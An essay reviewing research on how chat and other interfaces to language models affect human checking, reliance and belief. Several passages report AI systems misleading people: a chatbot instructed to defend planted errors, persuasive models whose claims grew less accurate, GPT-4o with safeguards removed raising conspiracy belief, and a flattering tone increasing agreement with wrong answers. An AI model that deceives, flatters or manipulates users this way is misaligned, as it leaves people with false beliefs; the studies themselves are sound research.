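# Interfaces for thinking with language models beyond the chatbot, and what they do to human judgement

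## What an interface decides when a person thinks with a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, until it can estimate which words are likely to come next in a given piece of text. In *Squish Meets Structure*, a talk on designing products with these models, Appleton (2023) gives the example "Rubber ducks are", which a model may complete with "yellow" or with something about bath toys. In the same way, a model is likely to continue a question with an answer, which is often right because much of the training text is accurate. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings to bring its replies closer to what people want.

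A language model writes fluent prose whether or not it is true. In one of Appleton's examples, someone asks ChatGPT three times, a few minutes apart, for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. The replies name George, then Yannick, then Chris, each with a different time, though no such record exists. Chat products have since gained web search, and a current model would probably spot the trick, but a wrong sentence still looks much like a right one.

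Most people meet language models through a chat interface, where user and model take turns sending messages and the work sits in one scrolling thread. The thread is separate from the model, so a program can send the same model a fixed instruction and put the reply anywhere on the screen. Several tools work without a conversation. Elicit runs a model over a stack of research papers and puts what it extracts into a table. TextFX, which Google built with rappers and poets, offers a handful of small tools for jobs such as finding a simile. Another writing tool colours a draft to show how sad or happy, or how concrete or abstract, the language is.

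These designs leave different amounts of work to the person, which affects how well they can judge the result. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the interface as a design problem of its own. They argue that better models have not removed two old difficulties, uncertainty about what a system can do and the complexity of its output. They start from two "gulfs" that the design theorist Donald Norman described in 1988. The gulf of execution lies between wanting something and knowing how to get the system to do it. The gulf of evaluation lies between seeing what the system did and knowing whether it was what one wanted. An empty chat box leaves both gulfs wide, because it accepts anything, so the user has to guess what it is good for, and it returns a block of prose that the user must assess unaided.

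### Five choices

One example in the same talk is the question of what side effects magnesium supplements have. In a chat window, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave a plausible list that Appleton was tempted to accept, though she had no way of finding out where it came from. Her alternative splits the job into steps. A program searches Google Scholar, a model ranks the papers by how closely their titles and abstracts match the question, and an ordinary filter sorts them by citations. The model then generates sub-questions, such as what dose causes the effects, how common they are and whether age matters, and condenses the findings. She concedes that the result might not be very different from GPT-4's first answer. Elicit sells the longer method, and the talk gives no measurements of which method is more accurate. But the two methods differ in what a reader can inspect, and the differences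 result from five choices built into every interface, whether or not its designers thought about them.

An interface determines how much of a task a person hands to the model at a time. Chat takes the whole question at once, while Appleton's pipeline gives the model small pieces. This is called decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts that someone can do and check separately. If one part goes wrong, a person can inspect that part. But somebody has to choose how to split the task, and a pipeline that ranks papers by title and abstract may never recover a good paper with an odd title.

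An interface also determines whether results stay in view. In a chat thread, replies scroll away, and a correction appears as a new message below the faulty version, which still looks just as valid. A table or a document keeps one current version in place. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compares a chat agent with a dashboard for industrial decision-makers, and describes the dashboard as a persistent overview and the chat as a sequential exchange. It draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems better when the display suits the task. Chat is enough for someone who wants yesterday's output from one machine, but someone using it to compare six machines over a month has to remember the earlier answers or keep scrolling back.

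Interfaces also differ in which intermediate steps they show and whether the user can change them. A reader who sees the list of retrieved papers may notice that every trial enrolled elderly patients and, if the list is editable, can fix that and rerun the later steps. Such a list is better evidence of what happened than a model's description of its own reasoning, because the list records what the program retrieved, while the description is more generated text. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice, discusses work on cases where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse.

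The fourth choice is what evidence to show with a claim. An interface can show the claim alone, with a link to a source, or with the passage that supports it. The record of which source or step a claim came from is usually called its provenance. An interface can keep this record in full and still make it tedious to consult.

Finally, an interface decides whether the person or the model commits to an answer first. If the model does, the person thinks with its answer already in view. Designs that make the person answer first, or do some other thinking before they can see the model's answer, are called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, designed three of them because people often accept an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong, and explanations did not appear to prevent this.

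The word "chat" means only that the person and the model take turns in a thread. A chat product can also attach quotations to its claims or show a plan before it starts. In the plain chat window that most people first used, however, the model took on the whole question and answered first, without showing its steps or any evidence.

### How chat became the default

Researchers wanted computers to do more than answer questions long before language models existed. For *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, though he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He once spent several hours converting the figures from six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only seconds to compare them. He proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses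 and judge the results, while machines do the routine work in between. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) asked how to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect at a screen three feet across who moves walls, checks for sun glare on the road outside, and keeps lists of specifications that grow into a linked structure. Another architect can later load that structure, explore it and add notes. On the choices above, Engelbart's workstation is nearly the opposite of a scrolling thread, because the work persists and the person can edit every part of it.

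*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes "cognitive outsourcing", in which a machine solves a problem and hands over the answer, from "cognitive transformation", in which a tool gives people new operations to think with. Its main example is a font tool. A model compresses each letter shape from 4,096 pixel values to 40 numbers. The tool averages those numbers over some bold fonts and over some non-bold ones, then subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction called "bolder", along which a user can move any font. The model has learned some of what type designers know, such as keeping the enclosed space in a capital A open as its strokes thicken, so users can apply such a rule without having to state it. Carter and Nielsen admit that the results look crude. They don't test whether anyone thinks better after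 using the tool, which they say is hard to measure. They also complain that many AI researchers treat interface design as making things pretty, a job for someone else once the hard work of training is over, and that criticism still applies.

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor, followed in June 2021. Appleton recalls that everyone suddenly cared when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, although the underlying technology had not changed that much. On her account, a good part of what changed that month was the interface. Chat has been the default since. In another essay, Appleton grants that chat is flexible, familiar and easy to implement, but calls it the lazy solution. She offers sketches of other interfaces, without user data. They include background characters who challenge a sentence as the user writes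 it, a map of causes and consequences, and a right-click menu that looks for evidence.

### Relying too much and too little

To find out whether any such design helps, researchers need to measure reliance, which is how people act on a model's output. Asking people how much they trust the model is not enough, because trust is an attitude, and a user may distrust a system and still have to use it. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately, which means avoiding both over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting right output).

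Researchers broadly agree on these words and disagree on the arithmetic. Figliè and colleagues list three tests in current use for calling reliance excessive:

1. The user accepts more often than the system is right.
2. The user accepts wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice.
3. The user gives up right first answers for wrong advice at a higher rate than wrong first answers for right advice.

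Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Acceptance is 92 per cent, over-reliance is 80 per cent (16 of 20), and under-reliance is 5 per cent (4 of 80). The user relies too much by the first test, because acceptance exceeds the system's 80 per cent accuracy, but not by the second, because the user accepts a larger share of the right answers (95 per cent) than of the wrong ones (80 per cent). The user corrects four errors but rejects four right answers, and so ends with 80 right, the same as the system alone.

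A user can pass the first test by accepting answers at random. If 80 of 100 answers are right and the user accepts four in five at random, they will accept about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Their acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but they judge only about 68 of the answers correctly.

The third test requires knowing what the user thought beforehand. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both produce the figures above, and both are initially wrong on 10 of the 80 questions that the system gets right. Of the 20 questions that the system gets wrong, Ana's initial answer is right on 4 and Ben's on all 20.

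| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 74 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Acceptance | 92% | 92% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 5% |
| Switched after first disagreeing | 6 of 14 (43%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Wrong at first, right advice: switched | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Right at first, wrong advice: stood firm | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Right at the end | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

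The advice helped Ana and harmed Ben, but the headline figures do not show this difference. Ana's 16 "over-reliant" acceptances were mistakes she had already made on her own, whereas Ben abandoned 16 right answers. Ana passes the third test and Ben fails it, because he gave up right answers at a rate of 80 per cent and wrong ones at a rate of 60 per cent.

Experiments such as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) report the two shares near the foot of the table as relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping one's own answer despite wrong advice). Both shares exclude questions on which the person and the system agreed from the start, because that agreement doesn't show who influenced whom. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, about ten use measures of this kind, about ten use older measures based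 only on the advice and the final answer, and two use a third scheme that assesses whether the technology's influence on the user did good or harm.

The finer measures need a first answer from the participant, so in 20 of the 22 experiments participants decided alone, saw the advice and then could revise. People who open a chat window usually have no answer yet. The measuring procedure fixes one of the five choices in advance by making the person answer first, so its results may not carry over to tools in which the model answers first.

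Language models make reliance harder to measure, because a page of prose holds many claims and a user may keep some, edit others and overlook the rest. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the "weight of advice" as one measure. Someone who guesses 40, reads 60 and settles on 55 has moved three-quarters of the way to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.75. The paper also describes a blunter approach, which is to test whether the person and system together do better than the person alone, without measuring reliance. Of the 22 reviewed experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI.

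### When it pays to check

Why would anybody accept 16 wrong answers out of 20? Perhaps because finding them cost too much. The verification cost of an output is the time and effort a user needs to find out whether it is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of going along with the machine. They make the case in words. A simple formula in the same spirit is that a user checks when

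*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of error that the user believes in, *L* is the loss from an error that slips through, and *c* is the verification cost. Say that the user believes in a 10 per cent chance of error and that an error would waste 60 minutes. Skipping the check then costs 6 minutes on average. If checking takes 10 minutes, nobody who reasons this way will check, and every error passes. If checking takes 3 minutes, everybody will. The model is no more accurate and the user no more diligent than before. A link to a long paper in one interface and the supporting sentence in another could easily make that seven-minute difference.

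A 10-minute check is worthwhile only if the user thinks that more than one answer in six is wrong, while the threshold for a 3-minute check is one in twenty. The formula overstates the value of checking because it assumes that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only half of the errors, it is worth 3 minutes instead of 6, so a 3-minute check saves only as much time as it takes. Because *p* is the user's estimate, someone who puts the chance of error at 2 per cent when it is really 10 will spend no more than 72 seconds checking.

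A person can also ignore the machine and do the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues use this option to explain why earlier experiments had mostly found that adding explanations to an AI's answers did not reduce over-reliance. They argue that in many of those experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to answer a question about a passage gains little from an explanation that is as tiring to read as the passage.

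They tested the idea in five studies. The 731 participants, who were online workers according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The studies mainly compared how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong, depending on whether they saw only its answer or also an explanation. Explanations made no difference with easy mazes but reduced over-reliance with harder ones, and reduced it more when they were easier to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard tasks.

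These experiments predate ChatGPT and involved no language model. A maze is also easier to check than a claim about magnesium, because a correct path is quick to confirm once someone has drawn it. Later results are mixed as well. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, cognitive forcing and second opinions improved reliance, but explanations based on examples or on the features of a case had no effect, nor did displaying the AI's uncertainty. These results could still fit the account based on the effort of checking if those explanations left checking as slow as before, but someone would have to time the checking to find out.

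Buçinca and colleagues take a less flattering view of users. They argue that people rarely think through each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the system. If that is right, people may skip even an easy check because they never stop to weigh the effort against the benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues answer that a forcing design also works through effort, since it makes the effort compulsory. I find this answer a little too accommodating, because it lets them count the other side's successes as support for their own theory.

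The two accounts differ on one prediction, whether easier checking reduces over-reliance when checking is optional, and in the maze tasks it did.

As models improve, users will check less, and by their own calculation they will be right to. If they believe the error rate is 1 per cent and the loss from an error is still 60 minutes, a check is worth only 36 seconds of their time. But the loss often falls on somebody else, such as a patient or the reader of a report. If the user bears only 10 of the 60 minutes, a check is worth one minute to them even at a 10 per cent chance of error, so they will skip a check that takes 3 minutes.

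## What the chat format does to search, judgement and belief

Chat users must put their request into words before they have any answer to check. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that this adds a third gulf to Norman's two. Before typing, a person has to envision what the model can do, how to word an instruction so that the model does it, and what a good result would look like. Suppose a factory manager suspects that the plant is wasting electricity. A dashboard of filterable charts and tables may have a panel showing how much energy each machine uses while idle, and seeing it gives the manager the idea of asking about idle machines. In a chat window, the manager has to come up with that idea unaided.

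The designer Amelia Wattenberger (2023) makes a similar complaint in her essay *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*. She argues that a good tool makes it clear how to use it, whereas users of a text box have to learn by trial and error which wordings work. Julian Lehr (2025), in *The Case Against Conversational Interfaces*, adds that typing a request is slower than clicking or using a keyboard shortcut. He would keep chat as a complement to graphical tools. Both essays draw on design experience and do not test their claims on users.

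A chat reply also replaces several sources with one answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), participants had to say which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several web sources wrongly call it the first, while others name the magpie. Someone who reads down a page of search results has a fair chance of noticing the disagreement. A chatbot that has searched the same pages may reply "Asian elephants", with a link, and a person who reads only that has no reason to suspect a dispute.

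Chatting with a language model also resembles talking with a person. One participant in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' (2026) study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, said that the way to do a ranking task was to ask GPT for an order and then "discuss with her about some controversial points". When a colleague defends an answer with good reasons, that is some evidence that the colleague knows the subject. It is much weaker evidence when a language model does the same, so a habit that works among people can mislead here.

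### What people like about chat

The case for chat is that people can type any question into one box without first learning a set of menus. Some of the best evidence comes from interviews. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) had 20 people, nearly all with a computer science background, use both a commercial factory dashboard and a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Each person did one simple lookup and one harder problem with each tool. One participant called the chatbot "one shot" and said "you don't even need to think about it".

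The dashboard also wasted participants' effort. They had to find the right view, remember a number, then switch to another view to compare. One zoomed in on a machine and could not find the way back. Some took notes by hand because the figures they needed were not shown together. The chatbot gathered the figures for them and could explain unfamiliar industrial terms on request.

But the same people trusted the chatbot less than the dashboard. When asked which they would choose for speed, 15 picked the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. When they needed to be confident, 18 picked the dashboard, 2 wanted both, and nobody picked the chatbot alone. They said the dashboard let them see the underlying values. With the chatbot, some repeated the same question to see whether the answer changed, which uses up some of the time that chat saves.

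Participants also said that a dashboard was useful when they did not yet know what to ask, because an overview can show something unexpected, and that the chatbot was useful once they had a definite question. This fits the argument about envisioning.

Their performance was less clear than their preferences. They were reliably faster with the chatbot on two of the four tasks and reliably more accurate on one, which was to find the cutting machine that would save the most money if it switched itself off when idle. Only ten people did each task with each tool, so the study could easily have missed real differences in either direction.

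### Chat against a dashboard

Figliè and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, between December 2025 and February 2026, with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. They gave 64 managers a GPT-4o chatbot and 70 a dashboard made for the experiment, assigning them partly at random while keeping the groups similar in data literacy and in familiarity with each kind of tool. Both tools used the same year of invented factory data. The managers did three tasks, always from easiest to hardest. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the other two required combining more information before deciding.

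After each task they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on things like effort and frustration. The table gives the main estimates. Accuracy is a score out of 100 against the researchers' answer key. The workload gap is on the statistical model's own scale, where zero means no difference and a positive number means the dashboard felt harder.

| | Easy task | Middle task | Hard task |
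|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, chat | 93 | 87 | 47 |
| Accuracy, dashboard | 86 | 83 | 50 |
| Time, chat | 81 seconds | 209 seconds | 380 seconds |
| Time, dashboard | 118 seconds | 181 seconds | 339 seconds |
| Workload gap | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Chat felt easier on all three tasks, although the gap on the hardest was less than half the gap on the easiest. These estimates contradict the paper's discussion, which says the advantage "disappeared" as tasks grew more complex. Chat saved time only on the easiest task, where its users were 37 seconds faster. Dashboard users were slightly faster on the other two, by margins that could be due to chance.

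Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy was 76 with chat and 73 with the dashboard, a difference that is also within the range of chance. On the easy task, chat led by about 8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 13. But according to the paper's discussion section, which cites a supplementary analysis, no single task showed a reliable difference, so this lead is tentative. On the hard task, people with the chatbot felt that they had worked less, but they were no faster or more accurate than people with the dashboard, and both groups got about half marks. Measuring only how the work felt would have made chat look like the better tool for this task.

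Figliè and colleagues think chat did worse relative to the dashboard as tasks got harder because of the scrolling thread. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Everyone did the hard task last, so dashboard users had more practice by then with a tool that takes longer to learn. GPT-4o may also have given worse answers to the harder questions. A newer model would give better answers, but it wouldn't help users keep six machines in view at once.

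The experiment also spared chat users from working out what to ask, which is what critics of the format complain about most. Each manager received a written task, and 29 of the 64 chat users pasted some or all of its text into the chatbot. They finished about 59 seconds faster on average than the other chat users, with the largest difference on the hard task. A manager at work starts with a vague worry and no text to paste. The experiment therefore hardly tests the gulf of envisioning, and its times probably make chat look faster than it would be at work.

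The managers who rated their own data literacy lowest scored about 12 points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while the others showed no reliable difference. This would fit the claim that chat needs no training and so helps people who struggle with charts. However, the planned comparison between the most and least data-literate managers did not confirm the pattern, and data literacy made no reliable difference to how either tool affected time or workload.

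The researchers also asked whether managers would act solely on what the tool had told them, and the two groups' answers did not differ reliably. Chat users were more willing than dashboard users to rely on their tool if they could verify its output with another analytical tool. These are stated intentions, not observed behaviour, and the questionnaire was new and unvalidated. The whole experiment also calls for caution because 100 of the 234 people who entered the main study dropped out or failed quality checks, and because one author holds a senior post at Zerynth. That company paid for access to GPT-4o, and its own analytics dashboard influenced the design of the experimental one, though the paper states that sponsors had no say in the research.

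### Chat against web search

For most people the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. In *Effects of LLM-Based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to research consumer products with either a search tool based on a language model or a traditional search engine. People using the model finished faster, made fewer queries and were more satisfied, and on routine questions they were about as accurate as those using the search engine. When the model gave wrong information, however, they tended to accept its first answer and were less accurate. The first version of this work dates from 2023, so the model's error rate is out of date.

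Other comparisons that Yazan and colleagues review had similar results. Across 24 tasks with Microsoft's Bing, people were more satisfied with the chat version and felt more successful, but they performed no better than with ordinary search. In another experiment, ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users and chose just as well. In a 2024 experiment with medical questions, however, people with access to an AI checked less and got fewer answers right than people without one. On average, then, chat saves effort with little loss of accuracy, but because most of the AI's answers are correct, the average doesn't show how people do when an answer is wrong.

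Accuracy on a quiz is also a narrow measure of what people get from a search. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants in all. People learned about an everyday topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, either from a model's summary or by following web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read the summary felt they had learned less deeply. Their advice was thinner and less original, and other people were less inclined to follow it.

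The difference persisted when both groups received the same core facts, and people still reported shallower knowledge when the summary included live web links. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the work of finding and combining sources, which the summary does for the reader. If they are right, the ready-made synthesis causes the problem, and the back-and-forth of chat has little to do with it. An AI summary above search results would then have the same effect, while a chatbot that returned a list of sources to read might not.

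### Checking when the web is one click away

People can use a chatbot and a search engine in the same browser, so they could use search to catch the chatbot's errors. Yazan and colleagues tested whether they do with 199 online participants, who answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown beside a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers set the chatbot's first answer to be right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

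The researchers planned to reuse questions from a public collection that two models had both answered incorrectly, but newer models answered most of them correctly. They kept one and wrote five more on topics where web sources conflict. Wrong answers are therefore rarer than this experiment suggests, and its results are about what people do when they get one.

Whether people checked depended far more on who they were than on the answer they got. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. If they had weighed the chance of error against the effort of checking each time, more of them would probably have varied from question to question. The pattern seems closer to the account by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people settle on a general rule about when to follow the system.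 The match is imperfect, because people opened websites somewhat more often when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot.

The rule that people followed depended largely on how much they already trusted chatbots. Those with more trust visited fewer outside sources and sent more messages to the chatbot, so some were in effect asking it to confirm its own claims. Whether trust helped or hurt depended on whether the chatbot was right. Participants also made very little use of the evidence in the thread. The chatbot was instructed to link to its sources, but only about 1 per cent of the ordinary websites that people opened came from those links.

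People who visited more websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues think participants started from the chatbot's answer and stopped as soon as one other source agreed with it. They may be right, but they picked the questions because the web is confusing on them, and searching might help more where sources agree. People who tended to consult a second AI tool were more accurate overall, and the researchers recommend doing so. The evidence for this advice is weak, because a given person did no better on the questions where they used other AI tools more. The people who used them may have been more capable users.

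### A friendlier tone

The same experiment tested the effect of making the chatbot seem more like a person. Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot and half got a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. The warm version had no reliable effect on whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. For someone who would otherwise have agreed half the time, that means agreeing about two-thirds of the time. Only 7 of the 199 mentioned the tone when they explained how they had decided what to trust.

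Warmth raised agreement with the chatbot's right answers by almost as much as with its wrong ones, though the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). These figures do not really support Yazan and colleagues' view that the danger is specific to wrong answers. A simpler reading is that a friendly tone makes people somewhat more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them. Warmth did not measurably reduce the number of questions people got right, perhaps because each question had four options and many people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one. The experiment gives some reason to worry about warmth, but a single result at this level of significance needs repeating.

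### Errors that the chatbot defends

Liu and colleagues studied longer pieces of work, where errors are easier to overlook than in a multiple-choice question with a single claim to accept or reject. They gave 77 people, recruited at two universities, a chatbot based on GPT-4 and asked them to rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word science article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's output, 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice. In one, sneezing flushed out cells instead of the particles described in the article. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone asked about them.

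The researchers scored over-reliance by how much the errors affected the final work, and recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. In the travel task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. People who kept few errors pasted one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the travel and summary tasks, reading the instructions carefully before turning to the chatbot was never among the patterns typical of high over-reliance. In the ranking task, some people went back to the chatbot for every item, while others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves.

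One small group hesitated for a long time before writing to the chatbot, then adopted its answer anyway. Pausing to think was sensible, but they took their doubts to the same chatbot that had made the errors. The participants who repeated a question to the factory chatbot did much the same, as did the trusting users in the warmth experiment. Asking the same chatbot again is the easiest check to make in a chat thread, because the message box is already there. It can expose an answer that changes between attempts, but not an error that the model makes consistently.

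This experiment cannot show that chat causes over-reliance, because nobody used a different interface. The conditions also encouraged participants to depend on the chatbot. They had 15 minutes for each job, a limit chosen to make them need it, and the instructions warned that they might be paid less if they did not use it or did not take the work seriously. Copying and pasting helps identify which users let errors through, but it may be as much a symptom of hurry or indifference as a cause of those missed errors.

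### Conversation as a way of changing minds

The chatbots in all these experiments helped with a task, but a chatbot can also argue for a position and answer each objection as it comes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement on it. Some participants instead read a fixed message of about 200 words written by a model. Conversation moved opinions further than the fixed message did, by about 41 per cent with GPT-4o and about 52 per cent with GPT-4.5.

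The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of dialogue, because a typical conversation lasted about nine minutes and contained far more material than 200 words. The amount of material seems to matter. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable facts and figures, while tailoring the argument to the person's characteristics added very little. So these conversations probably persuade people less through any feeling of companionship than through how quickly a model can answer each doubt with a relevant claim.

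Many of those claims were false. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A participant who wanted to check such a conversation would have had to look up dozens of claims separately, while each new reply arrived within seconds.

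In an earlier experiment, the same method moved people towards the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, which many models have since surpassed, then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

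People who believe that the moon landings were faked often know more supposed evidence than the friends who argue with them, and a general rebuttal leaves most of it unanswered. A chatbot can respond to each point as the believer raises it. This depends on the exchange of turns, and a dashboard or a table of papers has no obvious equivalent. It also depends on the user first putting the case into words, which is a drawback when the user is looking for information but helps here because it shows which evidence the model should address.

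The same procedure can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version produced similar results. Participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy more favourably than the one that argued against it. A later corrective conversation undid the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote a conspiracy theory. The effect of these conversations therefore depends heavily on instructions that the user normally never sees.

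## Breaking a question into steps that can be checked

Breaking a question into steps gives a user who doubts a chatbot's answer smaller things to check than one block of prose. Ought, the non-profit that first built Elicit, studied this idea as "factored cognition". Its *Factored Cognition* defines the term as splitting sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. The hypothesis is that people or models can do hard thinking this way even if none of them sees the whole task.

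Factored cognition requires each piece of work to make sense alone, which committees and factories don't require when they divide up work. For example, someone asked what a trial's control group drank needs to read only one paragraph of the paper and doesn't need an opinion about the drug. A second person can check the answer against the same paragraph. Whoever answers the small question never sees the main one, so the main question has less influence on the answer.

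### The recursive procedure

*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) teaches programmers to write such a split as a short recursive program, which can treat each sub-question the same way as the original. The version below adds a check, which the tutorial covers separately.

```
answer(question, depth):
    if depth is 0:
        return the model's direct answer to the question

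    subquestions = ask the model for 2 to 5 questions that would help,
                   each of which makes sense on its own

    for each subquestion:
        subanswer = answer(subquestion, depth - 1)    # a separate call
        if a check rejects the subanswer:
            repair it, or pass it to a person
        add the subquestion and subanswer to the findings

    return the model's answer to the question, given the findings
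```

The depth is the number of layers of sub-questions. Each split needs one call to the model to list the sub-questions and another to combine the findings. If each split produces four sub-questions, the program makes 1 call at depth 0, 6 at depth 1, 26 at depth 2 and 106 at depth 3, not counting the checks.

The tutorial tries this with GPT-3 on the question of how creatine, a dietary supplement, affects cognition. The direct answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With one layer of sub-questions, the answer was that the effect is mixed, and with two layers, the answer was that it is inconclusive. The later answers are more cautious, but the tutorial does not measure whether they are more accurate. All the answers relied on GPT-3's training, without retrieving any studies.

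The sub-answers may be more useful to a reader than the final answer. One is that creatine improves cognition in healthy adults, and another is that the evidence is mixed. A reader who sees both knows what to look up, but a single paragraph could easily have hidden the contradiction.

### Was the placebo adequate?

A placebo is a dummy treatment that keeps participants in a trial from knowing whether they are getting the real one. If they can tell, their expectations may affect the result, so anyone who relies on a drug trial should ask whether its placebo was adequate. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, wrote a program that answers part of this question, namely whether a trial used a placebo and what it was. In one of the trials they ran it on, researchers gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. Slightly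 simplified, the run went like this:

1. The program asked which groups the trial compared. The model answered "azithromycin" and "placebo".
2. It searched the paper for a description of each group. The placebo group got the liquid that normally carries the drug, without the drug, in an identical bottle.
3. It asked whether either group looked like a placebo group. The model answered yes.
4. It asked whether participants could tell which group they were in. The model again answered yes, so this branch of the program returned "unclear".
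5. In a separate branch, it asked of each paragraph in the paper whether the trial had used a placebo. The paragraph about the identically labelled bottles produced a yes.
6. It combined the two branches. One said yes and the other did not contradict it, so the final answer was yes.

The model's answer at step 4 is probably wrong, since the bottles were identical. By reading the record of each run, Reppert and colleagues discovered that half of the program had contributed nothing, which no one could have known from the final "yes" alone. Whenever the first branch found a likely placebo group, it also found that participants might be able to tell the placebo from the treatment, so it ended in "unclear".

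To judge whether the placebo was adequate, the program would need more sub-questions, such as whether the drug had side effects that gave it away and whether anyone asked participants to guess their group. In another trial from the same collection, people on the drug were at least as likely to guess that they were on the placebo, which is better evidence of an adequate placebo than a description of a bottle. Somebody would still have to weigh these findings, but could see each one and its source.

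### How errors add up

Each extra step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose that an answer depends on twenty steps, each of which is right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Now add a check that catches and repairs 80 per cent of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the chance that all twenty are right rises to

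0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.92

A hundred-step chain with this check is about as reliable as a twenty-step chain without it. The table also shows two cases where the check works less well.

| Check | Each step right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 67% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 99.6% | 92% |
| Repairs only 20% of errors | 98.4% | 72% |
| Repairs 80% of errors, but spoils 2.5% of right steps | 97.2% | 56% |

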